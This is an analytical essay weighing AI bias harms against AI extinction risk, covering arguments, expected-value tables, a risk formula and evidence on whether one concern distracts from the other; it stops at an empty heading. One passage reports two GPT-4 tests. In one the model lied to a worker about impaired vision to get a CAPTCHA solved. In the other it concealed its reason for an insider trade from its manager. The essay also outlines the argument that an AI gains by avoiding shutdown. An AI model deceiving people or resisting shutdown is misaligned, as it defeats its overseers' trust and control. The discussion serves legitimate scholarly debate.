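The dispute sharpened in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published a letter asking developers to pause work on systems more powerful than GPT-4. The letter cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as marking synthetic media, but objected that it addressed none of the harms already under way. These included exploited workers and stolen data, synthetic media that reproduces oppression, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They blamed the letter's priorities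 on *longtermism*, the view that improving the very long-term future is a major moral priority, and called it a "dangerous ideology". Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the statement, said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have".

Two months later, AI executives and researchers signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, replied that other AI risks "are as important, and are much more urgent". Burrell (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Ever-Receding Horizon of the Future*, questioned the timing, because Sam Altman of OpenAI had signed the statement soon after suggesting that European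 rules on present-day problems might force the company out of Europe. Burrell contrasted the statement with the harms documented by Gebru's research institute, DAIR, and by Joy Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League.

Recent versions of the argument cover more than bias. Gebru still criticises training data, and said in Democracy Now!'s *Deep Unlearning* (2026) that the internet "represents hegemonic views" and that Wikipedia is "overwhelmingly Western and male". But Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, complains mainly that data centres and the use of AI in war are neglected. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), Gebru calls extinction claims overblown and accuses AI companies of seeking to regulate themselves to escape existing laws. Duran (2026), in *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit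 Gebru)*, asks whether the apocalypse story is a marketing scheme to gain resources and power.

### Five premises

These critics don't set out their case formally, and not all of them would accept every part of it. But most versions rely on some combination of five premises:

1. Biased AI systems are harming people now.
2. The harm falls mainly on people with little power.
3. Known methods can reduce it.
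4. Extinction from AI is speculative.
5. The people who rank extinction first are an unrepresentative group.

### Droughts and rising seas

Few people in this dispute deny that biased AI systems already cause harm. *Isn't the real concern that people will misuse AI?*, an FAQ written from an AI safety perspective, calls bias a real problem that deserves attention. It attributes much of the problem to the societies that supply most of the training data and to the prejudices within them. It nevertheless focuses on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, on the grounds that its dangers are "both imminent and of the greatest importance".

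Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind current AI, accepts that it is important to address current harms but rejects the choice between doing so and reducing the risk of extinction. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, he asks whether we should ignore future rises in sea level because climate change is already causing droughts.

Bengio's comparison of AI's present harms to droughts and its extinction risk to rising seas works against anyone who would ignore a danger simply because it lies in the future. It is weaker against someone who only wants to deal with present harms first. It also assumes that the future danger is well established. Scientists can measure the sea and project its rise from known physical processes, but they have no comparable model of how AI might escape human control. A critic who thinks extinction is a fantasy would therefore reject the analogy.

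The climate comparison also supports Bengio's view because cutting emissions reduces both droughts and flooding. He thinks audits, oversight and tests for harm would similarly help with both discrimination and catastrophic risks from AI.

Lazar and colleagues ask why anyone should trust us to handle future AI if we won't do the hard work of fixing the AI we have. This is a good reason to use current problems as practice. A regulator that has never made a company correct a biased hiring program will probably struggle to make one delay a dangerous model. But success with the first wouldn't guarantee success with the second, because a dangerous model might hide its faults or cause a failure that nobody gets a chance to correct.

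### People with little power

Crawford's 2016 article ended by contrasting people for whom the danger was still to come with people already facing bias, for whom "the threats are here", as quoted by Boing Boing. To show how power affects who gets help, Crawford and Calo compared wealthy investors, who have a right to understand the financial decisions that people and algorithms make for them, with poor loan applicants, who often never learn why a lender refused them.

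Extinction would also kill people with little power, who make up most of the world's population, so their lack of power is not a reason to ignore the risk. It can still be a reason to give their present problems extra weight, especially if they can't solve them without outside help. A technology executive who fears superintelligence can pay for research on it, but a rental applicant rejected by screening software usually can't pay to have the software audited.

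How much extra weight to give a loss that falls on someone already badly off is a moral question. Some people might count it twice as heavily. Others might argue, as activists did about life insurance in the 1880s, that discrimination is an injustice society must end however small or large the loss. Neither view is enough to determine how bias compares with a small chance of everyone dying.

### Known methods

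Lazar and colleagues argue that we can reduce present risks now, without waiting for "some unpredictable scientific advance". The record partly supports them. Face-analysis companies greatly reduced their programs' errors on darker-skinned women within about a year of bad publicity. An auditor can retest such a program to see whether it has improved.

Other kinds of bias are harder to fix. Developers have no agreed target when they try to make a chatbot reflect more views on where an ageing mother should live, and Demir and colleagues' four training methods only slowed the growth of unequal treatment. Sometimes the obstacle is unwillingness to change. British police forces pressed to keep a face-search system they knew was biased, so a better method would have helped only if somebody had made them use it.

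Bias work still has the advantage over extinction-risk work on this point. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024), Olle Häggström, a mathematician who works mainly on AI safety, wrote that no convincing plan existed for giving a superintelligent system goals that match ours. He took this as a reason for more work, and possibly for slowing AI down. A sceptic could take it as a sign that more money would achieve little.

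Some writers deny that the two problems are separate. Häggström quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who noticed in 2022 that users had quickly got around ChatGPT's safeguards against racist slurs and drug recipes. Alexander concluded that the leading companies "do not know how to control their AIs", which should worry people concerned about either problem. Bengio likewise treats discrimination as one case of AI behaviour that doesn't match what people want.

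Some bias is a failure of control, as when a chatbot produces slurs its developer tried to prevent. But other biased systems do what their owners asked. If a company builds a hiring program to copy its past choices, and those choices were biased, better control would only make the program copy the bias more accurately.

### Whether extinction is speculative

Häggström thinks the most important issue between AI ethics and AI safety is whether the existential risk from AI is real. Meredith Whittaker, whom Häggström quotes as a critic from AI ethics, called it "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story". Häggström says that if she is right, there is a strong case for spending the resources on something else, but if she is wrong, calls to stop discussing the risk are dangerous.

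The argument that the risk is real has three steps:

1. People can build machines that far exceed human abilities in whatever is needed to take over the world. Evolution produced human intelligence by trial and error, and it would be surprising if the result were the best possible.
2. This may happen fairly soon.
3. Such a machine may have goals that conflict with ours unless its developers take great care. Intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals. And whatever its goal, a machine will usually have more success if it avoids being switched off and acquires more resources.

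Burrell objects that a threat of this kind "creates urgency, but is ultimately unfalsifiable", because nobody can disprove something that hasn't happened yet. That is true of the final event, but people can test the steps. The second step would look much weaker if AI had stopped improving after 2023, and the third would too if models always respected the limits their developers set.

Neither has happened. AI has kept improving. Progress up to GPT-4 had already surprised Bengio, who considerably shortened his earlier estimate that superhuman AI was 20 to 100 years away.

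Häggström cites two early tests in which GPT-4 behaved deceptively. In one, the model asked a worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs, and falsely told the worker that it had impaired vision. In the other, a simulation of share trading, it acted on an inside tip although management disapproved of insider trading, then hid the real reason for the trade from its manager. Häggström calls such cases isolated and relatively harmless, but fears that a larger model might learn to deceive people more widely.

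These tests make it hard to dismiss deception by AI as science fiction. They don't show that the model wanted power or had secret goals, since in both tests people gave it a task that deception helped it complete. They also don't show that a model could resist a determined effort to shut it down, let alone kill everyone. A person can accept both results and still think extinction is very unlikely.

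Gebru and colleagues warned in 2023 that describing AI systems as if they were people shifts responsibility away from the companies that build them.

Lazar and colleagues put a different challenge to the signatories of the extinction statement. If they believe that today's systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, they should shut down their data centres. If they don't believe this, the risk is less urgent than they imply. Company heads could reply that their rivals would carry on without them, but this doesn't explain why they keep trying to stay ahead. Häggström also criticises the heads of leading companies for endorsing safety while racing forward. Lazar and colleagues' challenge is weaker against researchers who do want a halt. It also leaves out a middle position, that current systems are safe enough but little time is left to prepare for later ones.

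Bengio also distinguishes *unlikely* scenarios from *uncertain* ones. A scenario is unlikely if we have good reason to expect it won't happen, and uncertain if it seems broadly plausible but we can't fill in the details. The sensible response to an uncertain scenario is to investigate it. "Speculative" can mean either, and critics who show that the details are unclear haven't shown that the probability is low.

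### Comparing expected lives

One way to compare a common harm with an unlikely disaster is by *expected value*, the size of each outcome multiplied by its probability.

Suppose one programme spares each of a million people a harm as bad as losing 1 per cent of a life, or about ten months of an 80-year life. Someone rejected by hiring software might suffer that much harm from years of lower pay. The programme's benefit is equivalent to 10,000 lives (1,000,000 × 0.01). Another programme reduces the chance of human extinction by one in a million. With about 8 billion people alive, its benefit is equivalent to 8,000 lives (8,000,000,000 × 0.000001).

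The bias programme wins, but not by much. The table changes one estimate at a time.

| Change | Bias programme | Extinction programme |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 8,000 |
| The harm is worth 0.7% of a life | 7,000 | 8,000 |
| Only 750,000 people benefit | 7,500 | 8,000 |
| Extinction risk falls by 1.5 in a million | 10,000 | 12,000 |
| Extinction risk falls by 1 in 10 million | 10,000 | 800 |
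| 100 billion future people also count | 10,000 | 108,000 |

The ranking reverses if the harm is worth less than 0.8 per cent of a life or if the reduction in risk is more than 1.25 in a million, and nobody knows either figure that precisely.

The last row shows why longtermism matters so much in this dispute. If future people count as much as living ones, and there could be very many, a tiny reduction in extinction risk will outweigh almost any present benefit. Häggström still accepts this argument but recommends using it less in public, because people alive today have enough at stake to justify concern. If only people alive today count, the comparison is close enough that the other estimates matter.

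### Where the probabilities come from

Bengio suggests breaking the risk of a catastrophe into four questions, assuming in each case that regulation doesn't change:

- A: Within ten years, will we know how to build superhuman AI that a midsize company can afford?
- B: If so, will somebody tell it to do something catastrophic?
- C: If so, will somebody instruct it in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned?
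- D: If B or C happens, will existing defences protect us?

The answers combine as follows:

risk = P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × [1 − P(D)]

The middle part is the chance that at least one of B and C happens, treating the two as independent. Two people with different but not absurd opinions might fill in the formula like this:

| | A | B | C | D | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More worried | 50% | 20% | 20% | 90% | 1.8% |
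| Less worried | 10% | 5% | 5% | 99% | 0.01% |

Their results differ by a factor of about 185, though no single answer differs by more than a factor of ten. Bengio suggests averaging the result over many experts' answers, which summarizes their opinions, but the experts could still be wrong. The formula also covers more than extinction, since Bengio counts the destruction of democracy and human rights as a catastrophe.

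The one-in-a-million reduction is even harder to measure. For the more worried person, defences would have to improve from 90 per cent to about 90.0006 per cent, a change no experiment could detect. But an auditor could check roughly how many people a bias programme had helped, even if the value of the help remained debatable.

### Objections to such sums

People can easily skew an estimate that nobody can check towards the conclusion they prefer. That is a reason to distrust close results, such as 10,000 against 8,000, but not to treat the risk as zero, which is also an estimate. Even the less worried person's figures would mean about 780,000 expected deaths if the catastrophe killed everyone.

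Some people deny that enough small losses can add up to a death. They would not let one person die to spare a hundred people a loss of 1 per cent each, so they consider the bias programme's figure of 10,000 "lives" misleading. Others say that the sum leaves out injustice, because it counts a month lost to discrimination the same as a month lost to bad luck.

According to Time, Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argue that certain ideologies common among builders of advanced AI make people willing to tolerate almost any means if it makes a good outcome even slightly more likely. If 108,000 lives depend on a change too small to measure, as in the table, somebody could use that figure to excuse real harm to thousands of people today. Rules that forbid certain means would prevent this, and people who accept such rules can still use expected value to choose between two harmless programmes.

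### Urgency, importance and the next pound

Much of the argument conflates three questions: how much is at stake in total (*importance*), how much we lose by waiting (*urgency*), and what one more unit of effort would achieve. The third matters most to someone with money or time to give.

The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton distinguishes the importance of a risk from its urgency. In a remark that Häggström quotes, Hinton considers the possibility that AI will replace us as the "apex intelligence" a more serious threat to humanity than bias, but adds that bias and discrimination are "happening now and need to be confronted urgently". Häggström accuses Gebru and Torres of maliciously cutting off the end of this sentence when they quoted it. Lazar and colleagues could agree that bias is urgent, but they think other AI risks are just as important as extinction.

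A future harm can be more urgent than a present one. Someone who loses a job offer this year may never get it back, so delay in dealing with bias does harm. But if superhuman AI were five years away and building safeguards took five years, waiting one year could be disastrous. If it were fifty years away, waiting would be much less dangerous, and researchers might do better work later with real systems to study. The disagreement about urgency is therefore largely about when superhuman AI will arrive. The FAQ calls the danger imminent, and Bengio gave a 95 per cent chance that superhuman AI would arrive within 5 to 20 years. Lazar and colleagues thought that most signatories of the 2023 statement expected runaway AI to be "a way off yet".

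A problem's importance and urgency don't determine how much good the next pound spent on it would do. If the bias programme above cost £20 million and the extinction programme £10 million, the first would save the equivalent of 500 lives per million pounds and the second 800, reversing their order. The best use of money also changes as projects receive funding, because funders who choose well pay for the most promising work first. Someone could therefore think extinction is the larger problem and still, without contradiction, give the next pound to an audit of hiring software, or the reverse.

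The calculations also assume that work on bias and work on extinction risk compete. An auditor who can inspect a company's models might find both kinds of fault, which would make the choice between them less important. Whether public concern about extinction takes attention away from bias is a separate question that researchers can study directly.

### Does it matter who ranks the risks?

Crawford wrote in a 2016 article that the loudest voices on superintelligence were "affluent white men". Bengio concedes much of the point, writing that the people who develop AI are a small, unrepresentative group, often white men with computer science degrees from the richest countries. The people who decide which dangers of AI get priority may therefore have the same demographic skew as its training data.

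Gebru and Torres go further and examine the group's ideas. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Brennan's *The "TESCREAL" Bungle* describes transhumanism as the belief that we should use technology to enhance human beings, for example by giving them far longer lives. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* summarises Gebru and Torres's thesis that the values behind much of the effort to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual task, have their roots in twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. They also argue that discriminatory attitudes from that tradition remain widespread in the movement, and that its members use the language of "safety" to avoid accountability.

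Brennan asks whether the label is informative. Häggström admits that the movements are connected, and that the heads of leading companies talk about safety while racing to build more powerful systems. But he calls the search for links to eugenics "grievance archaeology".

An idea's origins can't show that it is false. Francis Galton and Karl Pearson, both eugenicists, developed the statistics of correlation, which researchers now use to measure discrimination. Similarly, whether a powerful AI system would resist being switched off depends on how it works, regardless of who first worried about it. The same principle applies to the critics' arguments. Häggström suggests, in what he labels speculation, that people who see society mainly as a conflict between privileged and marginalised groups may find it hard to accept a danger that would kill everyone alike. Even if this is true, it would explain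 why some critics reject the risk but wouldn't show that they are mistaken.

The source of a ranking can still be a good reason to check it. Wealthy people who have never lost a job to a biased program may underestimate the harm this does. Lazar and colleagues note that the industry leaders who signed the extinction statement had proposed rules that would strengthen their own position, and compare them to people who want to profit from bringing fire and also "be trusted as the firefighters". These leaders have an interest in the answer, so others should look for evidence that doesn't come from them. University researchers may provide some, although Gebru and colleagues say many of them depend on Silicon Valley's money.

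Representation matters more for some parts of the ranking than for others, much as in Coyne's distinction between the roles of annotators. Expertise matters more than a fair sample for estimating the chance that a model escapes control. But expertise can't settle how to weigh an injustice that is certain against a small chance of disaster, and a group of affluent men has no special authority on that question. Gebru and colleagues want immigrants, artists, gig workers and the people who filter AI outputs to have a say. Asking them would make the ranking fairer, but they might not put bias first.

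The most practical proposal from Gebru and Torres is that researchers should work on defined tasks, for which they can develop safety protocols, instead of trying to build a system that is supposed to know everything. This proposal doesn't depend on who holds which ideas. A developer can test a program that looks for tumours against known cases, but can't list everything that people might ask of a general system. Bengio also considers specialised systems much safer, because people are unlikely to lose control of them. Developers who followed this advice would avoid building the kind of system that worries people who fear extinction, even if the two sides rejected each other's reasons.

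## Whether concern about extinction takes attention from bias

The *distraction argument*, which Crawford was already making in 2016, is that talk of existential risk draws attention and resources away from the harms AI causes now. This is a claim about cause and effect, unlike the previous section's comparison of expected lives, so people who disagree about the size of each risk can still test it against evidence.

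### The argument in premises

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, collected versions of the argument from newspapers, blogs and interviews, and restated it as two premises and a conclusion:

1. Talk of existential risk increases hype and investment in AI. It lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, lets companies steer public discussion towards future risks, and leads politicians to focus their bills on future AI.
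2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the real harms that AI causes today.
3. Therefore it distracts from those harms.

Swoboda and colleagues ask whether each effect exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would make people neglect present harms.

| Claimed effect | Their main objection |
|---|---|
| More hype and investment | The success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation |
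| Executives dominate policy debates | Executives already had money and power, as in the tobacco and energy industries |
| Companies steer discussion towards the future | Companies also respond to present faults, as when Google withdrew an image generator over biased and inaccurate pictures |
| Politicians focus on future AI | In 2024 California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk |

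They conclude that the argument is "largely unsupported", though they accept that some distraction may occur. One of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 pause letter. His affiliation is a reason to check their conclusion, though it doesn't make the conclusion wrong.

Some of the objections are weaker than the verdict implies. Google's response to one embarrassing product is weak evidence of what companies tell legislators. The California example is also out of date, because the state has since passed SB 53, which sets transparency requirements for AI companies' safety frameworks (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026*).

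If the premises are wrong, the argument doesn't support its conclusion, but the conclusion could still be true. Concern about extinction could take resources from bias work in some other way, for example by narrowing what a government institute studies.

The second premise assumes that attention to one danger comes at the expense of the other. But extinction might instead draw attention from subjects unrelated to AI, and people who start to worry about one danger of AI may begin to notice others. The effect may differ between the public, funders, researchers and governments.

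### Public opinion

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the public's reaction to news about AI in three online experiments. Between February and June 2024 they recruited 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in the United Kingdom and the rest in the United States. Some participants read five news headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, each with a short opening text. Others read five about present harms or five about benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the results.

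Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a scale from 1 to 5. The table shows how the same headlines changed ratings of present harms. The p-value is the chance of a difference at least as large as the one shown if the headlines had no effect, adjusted because the researchers tested many hypotheses.

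| Rating of present harms | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing them | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The only clear result goes against the distraction argument, because people who had read about extinction thought AI was more capable of causing present harms. The one result that supports the argument, the fall of 0.42 in May, narrowly missed statistical significance at the usual 0.05 level and did not recur in the larger June experiment. Half the participants in May were British and all in June were American, so a small effect in Britain remains possible. Even after reading about extinction, participants still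 rated present harms as more likely than existential ones.

Participants in these experiments could raise one rating without lowering another, but a foundation can't spend the same money on two causes. The experiments also measured reactions to five headlines, whereas officials and funders may have followed the debate for years. The results are good evidence that alarming news about extinction doesn't make ordinary readers indifferent to bias, but they can't show how governments and funders divide their resources. They also don't establish that news about bias leaves concern about extinction unchanged.

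Arvind Narayanan, who co-wrote the reply to the 2023 extinction statement with Lazar and Howard, has since said in a post quoted by *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* that he was "wrong about the distraction argument". He thinks concern about extinction has not distracted from other harms, either in individual opinion or in the coalitions that influence policy. In his view, safety and ethics campaigners have often benefited from each other's efforts since 2023, though they are generally unwilling to work together.

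### Money and public interest

Swoboda and colleagues also point to evidence on policy, funding and internet searches from 2023, when extinction became a prominent subject. President Biden's executive order on AI that October covered bias, fraud and job losses. The British government's AI Safety Summit the next month devoted three of its four roundtables on risk to extreme dangers. Its organisers said existing international processes and national governments were better placed to deal with bias.

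Two of the best-known organisations working on present harms received larger grants. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, about $443,000 a year, up from about $114,000 a year under a 2021 grant. Ford's support for DAIR, Gebru's institute, rose from about $333,000 to $550,000 a year. In November ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work on present harms but did not say how soon they would spend it.

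These grants make it unlikely that the extinction debate quickly cut off funding for work on bias. But foundations often plan grants months ahead, and they might have given more without the debate. Both organisations also have famous founders, so their income is a poor guide to the income of smaller groups.

The search data is mixed. After allowing for general interest in AI, a rise of one standard deviation in Google searches about existential risk was associated with a fall of 0.3 standard deviations in searches about copyright and 0.1 in searches for "AI ethics". Searches for the Algorithmic Justice League rose by 0.3, and searches for "algorithmic bias" rose by 0.2, though the second rise could be chance. These associations don't prove cause and effect, since people may look up a critic's organisation because they have just read an article about extinction.

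More recent figures suggest extinction never held much of the public's attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, report that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low despite the open letters and the summit. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when the press covered suicides linked to AI. The researchers also tested campaign messages on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to move people to act, while messages about existential risk had the least in every demographic group.

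So few people look up extinction risk from AI that it can hardly be taking much public attention from bias. Trippenbach and colleagues think that stories about bias can also seem remote from people's lives, so concerns about jobs and children may draw more attention from bias than extinction does. They add that when the public cares little about an issue, elites and institutions mostly decide policy. Concern about extinction could therefore change what researchers and officials work on even if it has little effect on the public.

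### Research papers

In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) measured how the balance of research has changed by having a language model read the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers accepted by ten leading conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics.

| | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All accepted papers | 6,946 | 20,160 |
| Safety papers | 34 (0.5%) | 1,282 (6.4%) |
| Ethics papers | 318 (4.6%) | 1,213 (6.0%) |
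| Ethics papers that focus on race | 17 (0.2%) | 69 (0.3%) |

Safety overtook ethics as a share of machine learning papers in 2025. The ethics share stayed between roughly 5 and 7 per cent throughout, so safety's gains came from other areas of machine learning. Ethics might have grown faster if safety had not attracted so many researchers, but these counts can't show whether it would have.

Most of the growth in safety research was also in subjects other than extinction scenarios. Interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and alignment training made up 72 per cent of the safety papers. Only 28 papers, or 1.3 per cent, dealt mainly with controlling AI systems, scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risks. Companies have commercial reasons to want a chatbot that follows instructions and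 resists attacks, whatever they think about extinction.

Of the 2,182 safety papers, 8 mention race and none names Black communities, partly because of how Silva and Oduro defined the two fields. They told the model to count a paper as safety if it was mainly about aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems, and as ethics if it was mainly about harm to people and groups, such as discrimination. A paper about a chatbot's racial bias therefore normally counts as ethics, even if its authors consider it safety research. The model also read only abstracts, so it would miss a test for racial bias described later in a paper.

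Silva and Oduro acknowledge that their definitions influence the result, and they added checks that don't depend on those definitions. Only 3 of the 254 papers that focus on race describe the racial harm in the vocabulary of safety. More than half of the 254 appeared at three ethics conferences that publish 2.5 per cent of all the papers. Both findings support the view that most safety researchers don't treat racism as part of their subject.

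They also report that 11 per cent of safety papers mention harm to people or social groups, compared with 78 per cent of ethics papers. This comparison is less informative because they did not count catastrophic risk alone as such harm, so an abstract about AI helping somebody make a biological weapon would not qualify.

Silva and Oduro conclude that safety researchers treat some people's suffering as catastrophe and dismiss other people's as mere bias. Their figures show that safety researchers neglect race, but not that safety research took researchers or money from the study of race, where output grew about as fast as in the rest of ethics.

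Researchers in the two fields also rarely work together. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, used keywords and a language model to find 6,442 safety or ethics papers from 12 conferences. They mapped co-authorship among the 4,564 researchers with at least two papers. In this network, 83.1 per cent of the links joined researchers from the same field.

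The separation is incomplete, since the keywords placed about half these researchers in both fields. Some of the study's evidence for a fragile connection is also weak. The best-connected 1 per cent of authors lay on 58 per cent of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. But when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 53 per cent, so this dependence on a few people mostly reflects how co-authorship works in general. A better sign of separation is that only 16.9 per cent of safety–ethics pairs were within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5 per cent in the shuffled network.

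The separation between AI safety and AI ethics research makes it easier for safety researchers to overlook problems that ethics researchers have already documented, but it does not mean that one field is taking resources from the other.

### Government institutes

The British government under Rishi Sunak set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023. The Independent reported that the institute's remit ranged from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary in the next government, renamed it the AI Security Institute. The government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech", but also quoted Kyle as saying that its work "won't change".

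Both statements could be true if the institute had done little work on bias. The UK government told Parliament that the institute's work didn't centre on deciding what counts as bias and discrimination. Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of a parliamentary committee that the department was addressing bias through other programmes, such as its Fairness Innovation Challenge. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, was still "deeply concerned", according to The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*.

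Concern about extinction is at most part of the explanation. In his letter, Kyle names chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as the institute's priorities, and mentions danger from the models themselves only near the end. Days earlier, at a summit in Paris, the American vice-president, JD Vance, had called for less AI regulation, and neither Britain nor the United States had signed the summit's declaration on responsible AI, as Fortune (2025) reported. Britain's new government wanted economic growth and good relations with Washington, which gave it other reasons to drop the subject of bias. Whether work on bias suffered depends on how much money and staff the other programmes received.

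In the United States, the change of government explains reduced attention to bias much better than concern about extinction does. In early March 2025, the National Institute of Standards and Technology sent a revised research agreement to the organisations that worked with the American AI Safety Institute, according to Biometric Update. *AI Bias is Not Ideological. It's Science* (Smith, 2025) describes how the revision removed "AI fairness", "AI safety" and "responsible AI" from the skills expected of these organisations and told scientists to prioritise reducing "ideological bias". Officials would hardly have deleted "AI safety" if concern about extinction had been pushing out concern about bias.

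Later changes followed the same pattern. The Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. In May 2026 NIST also dropped "Safety" from the name of its group of partner organisations, which will focus on measurement, innovation and adoption, according to ANSI's *NIST Expands and Renames Its AI Consortium, Invites New Members* (2026). In July 2025, the month of the order on "woke AI", the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its guide to managing AI risks. NIST is revising the guide, according to a notice on its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). Civil rights advocates fear that federal policy will also hinder states that want to regulate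 discriminatory AI, Brown (2026) reports in *Civil Rights Groups Warn AI Could Become the Next Front*.

*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* reverses the distraction argument by claiming that hostility to "ethics" has made the administration and many members of Congress hostile to the word "safety", and so less willing to listen to warnings about extinction. The deletion of both terms from NIST's agreement fits this account, but a general dislike of AI regulation would explain it equally well.

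### The international report and company frameworks

The *International AI Safety Report*, which summarises research for governments and is chaired by Yoshua Bengio, dropped bias because it narrowed its focus to the most advanced systems. The first edition (2025) had a section on bias, which noted that training data disproportionately represents English-speaking and Western cultures. The second covers only "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. Bengio and colleagues state that this scope excludes bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, and that they want the report to complement other assessments, including one by a United Nations panel.

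No single election explains this, since more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated experts to advise on the report. Britain's renamed institute provided much of the report's secretariat and may have had some influence, but the writers had full discretion over the content. Concern about extinction isn't the whole explanation either, because the new edition still covers scams, job losses and people's reliance on AI. Roytburg and Miller complained that the first edition largely neglected bias, which was unfair because it had a section on the subject, but this would be a reasonable criticism of the second edition.

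Many AI companies have published frameworks that describe which dangers they will test for and what they will do if a model becomes too risky. Bengio and colleagues compare the frameworks of 12 companies. Most concentrate on weapons, cyber-attacks, and AI that could escape control or speed up AI research. Only two cover discrimination. Nvidia's includes "unlawful discrimination at scale", and Cohere's includes outputs that lead to illegal discrimination. Silva and Oduro point out that in most of the others, no level of racial disparity would trigger extra safeguards.

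Concern about catastrophe is the most likely reason that these frameworks omit bias, because the companies wrote them to meet international commitments on the safety of advanced AI. A company may still work on bias under another policy. Under Microsoft's framework, for example, models with low or medium risk go through the company's separate responsible AI programme. But the frameworks are becoming more important as laws such as SB 53 start to refer to them, so a harm they omit may get less scrutiny.

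### Where the two concerns help each other

Some tools are useful for work on both bias and extinction risk. Roytburg and Miller suggest that bias auditors could use interpretability methods from safety research. Suppose a hiring model gives lower scores to applicants who write in African American English. An auditor who found the internal activity that represents the dialect could suppress it and see whether the scores changed. Someone looking for deception could use the same technique on a different part of the model. Roytburg and Miller also propose tests that require a model both to resist attacks and to treat groups fairly.

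Silva and Oduro found 91 safety papers on evaluating harm and trustworthiness, a category that explicitly includes biased outputs, but race was not a major topic in any of them.

Safety researchers also need to know whose values an AI system should follow. If a company could make a powerful model do exactly what its staff wanted, it would have solved the problem of control, but the model's decisions would all reflect the staff's outlook. Roytburg and Miller think methods developed in ethics research for involving affected people could help safety researchers define the "human values" they aim for. Bengio and colleagues leave bias out of their second edition, but they list pluralistic alignment among its technical safeguards and warn that it is hard to balance competing views in a way that most people accept.

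Better institutions would help with both problems too. Swoboda and colleagues discuss the argument that AI becomes dangerous only in combination with human failings, such as carelessness about training data or regulators who represent only one interest. On this view, existential risk needs little separate work because we already have other reasons to correct these failings. Swoboda and colleagues agree that correcting them would reduce many serious risks, but don't think it would be enough. For example, several careful teams might each publish harmless results that become dangerous when somebody combines them.

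Present harms might lead to an existential catastrophe. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes *decisive* risks, such as a sudden takeover by superintelligent AI, from *accumulative* ones, in which smaller harms build up until society can't recover. Hoes and Gilardi cite this work to support the view that existential and immediate risks need not exclude each other. For instance, biased decisions might weaken trust in courts and employers while one-sided chatbots deepen political divisions, leaving a country less able to survive a later crisis.

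This remains only a possibility unless someone shows that the harms reinforce each other faster than people correct them. Societies have lasted for centuries despite severe discrimination, so biased AI would probably be a small part of any such collapse. The argument is also harder to make if existential risk means only extinction, as Swoboda and colleagues define it, because these harms would be much less likely to cause extinction than a lasting collapse.

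Silva and Oduro would object to making racism's importance depend on such a chain of events. They argue that anti-Blackness, which people used to justify slavery and colonialism, is already catastrophic, whether or not it ever threatens everyone else.

### Where they still compete

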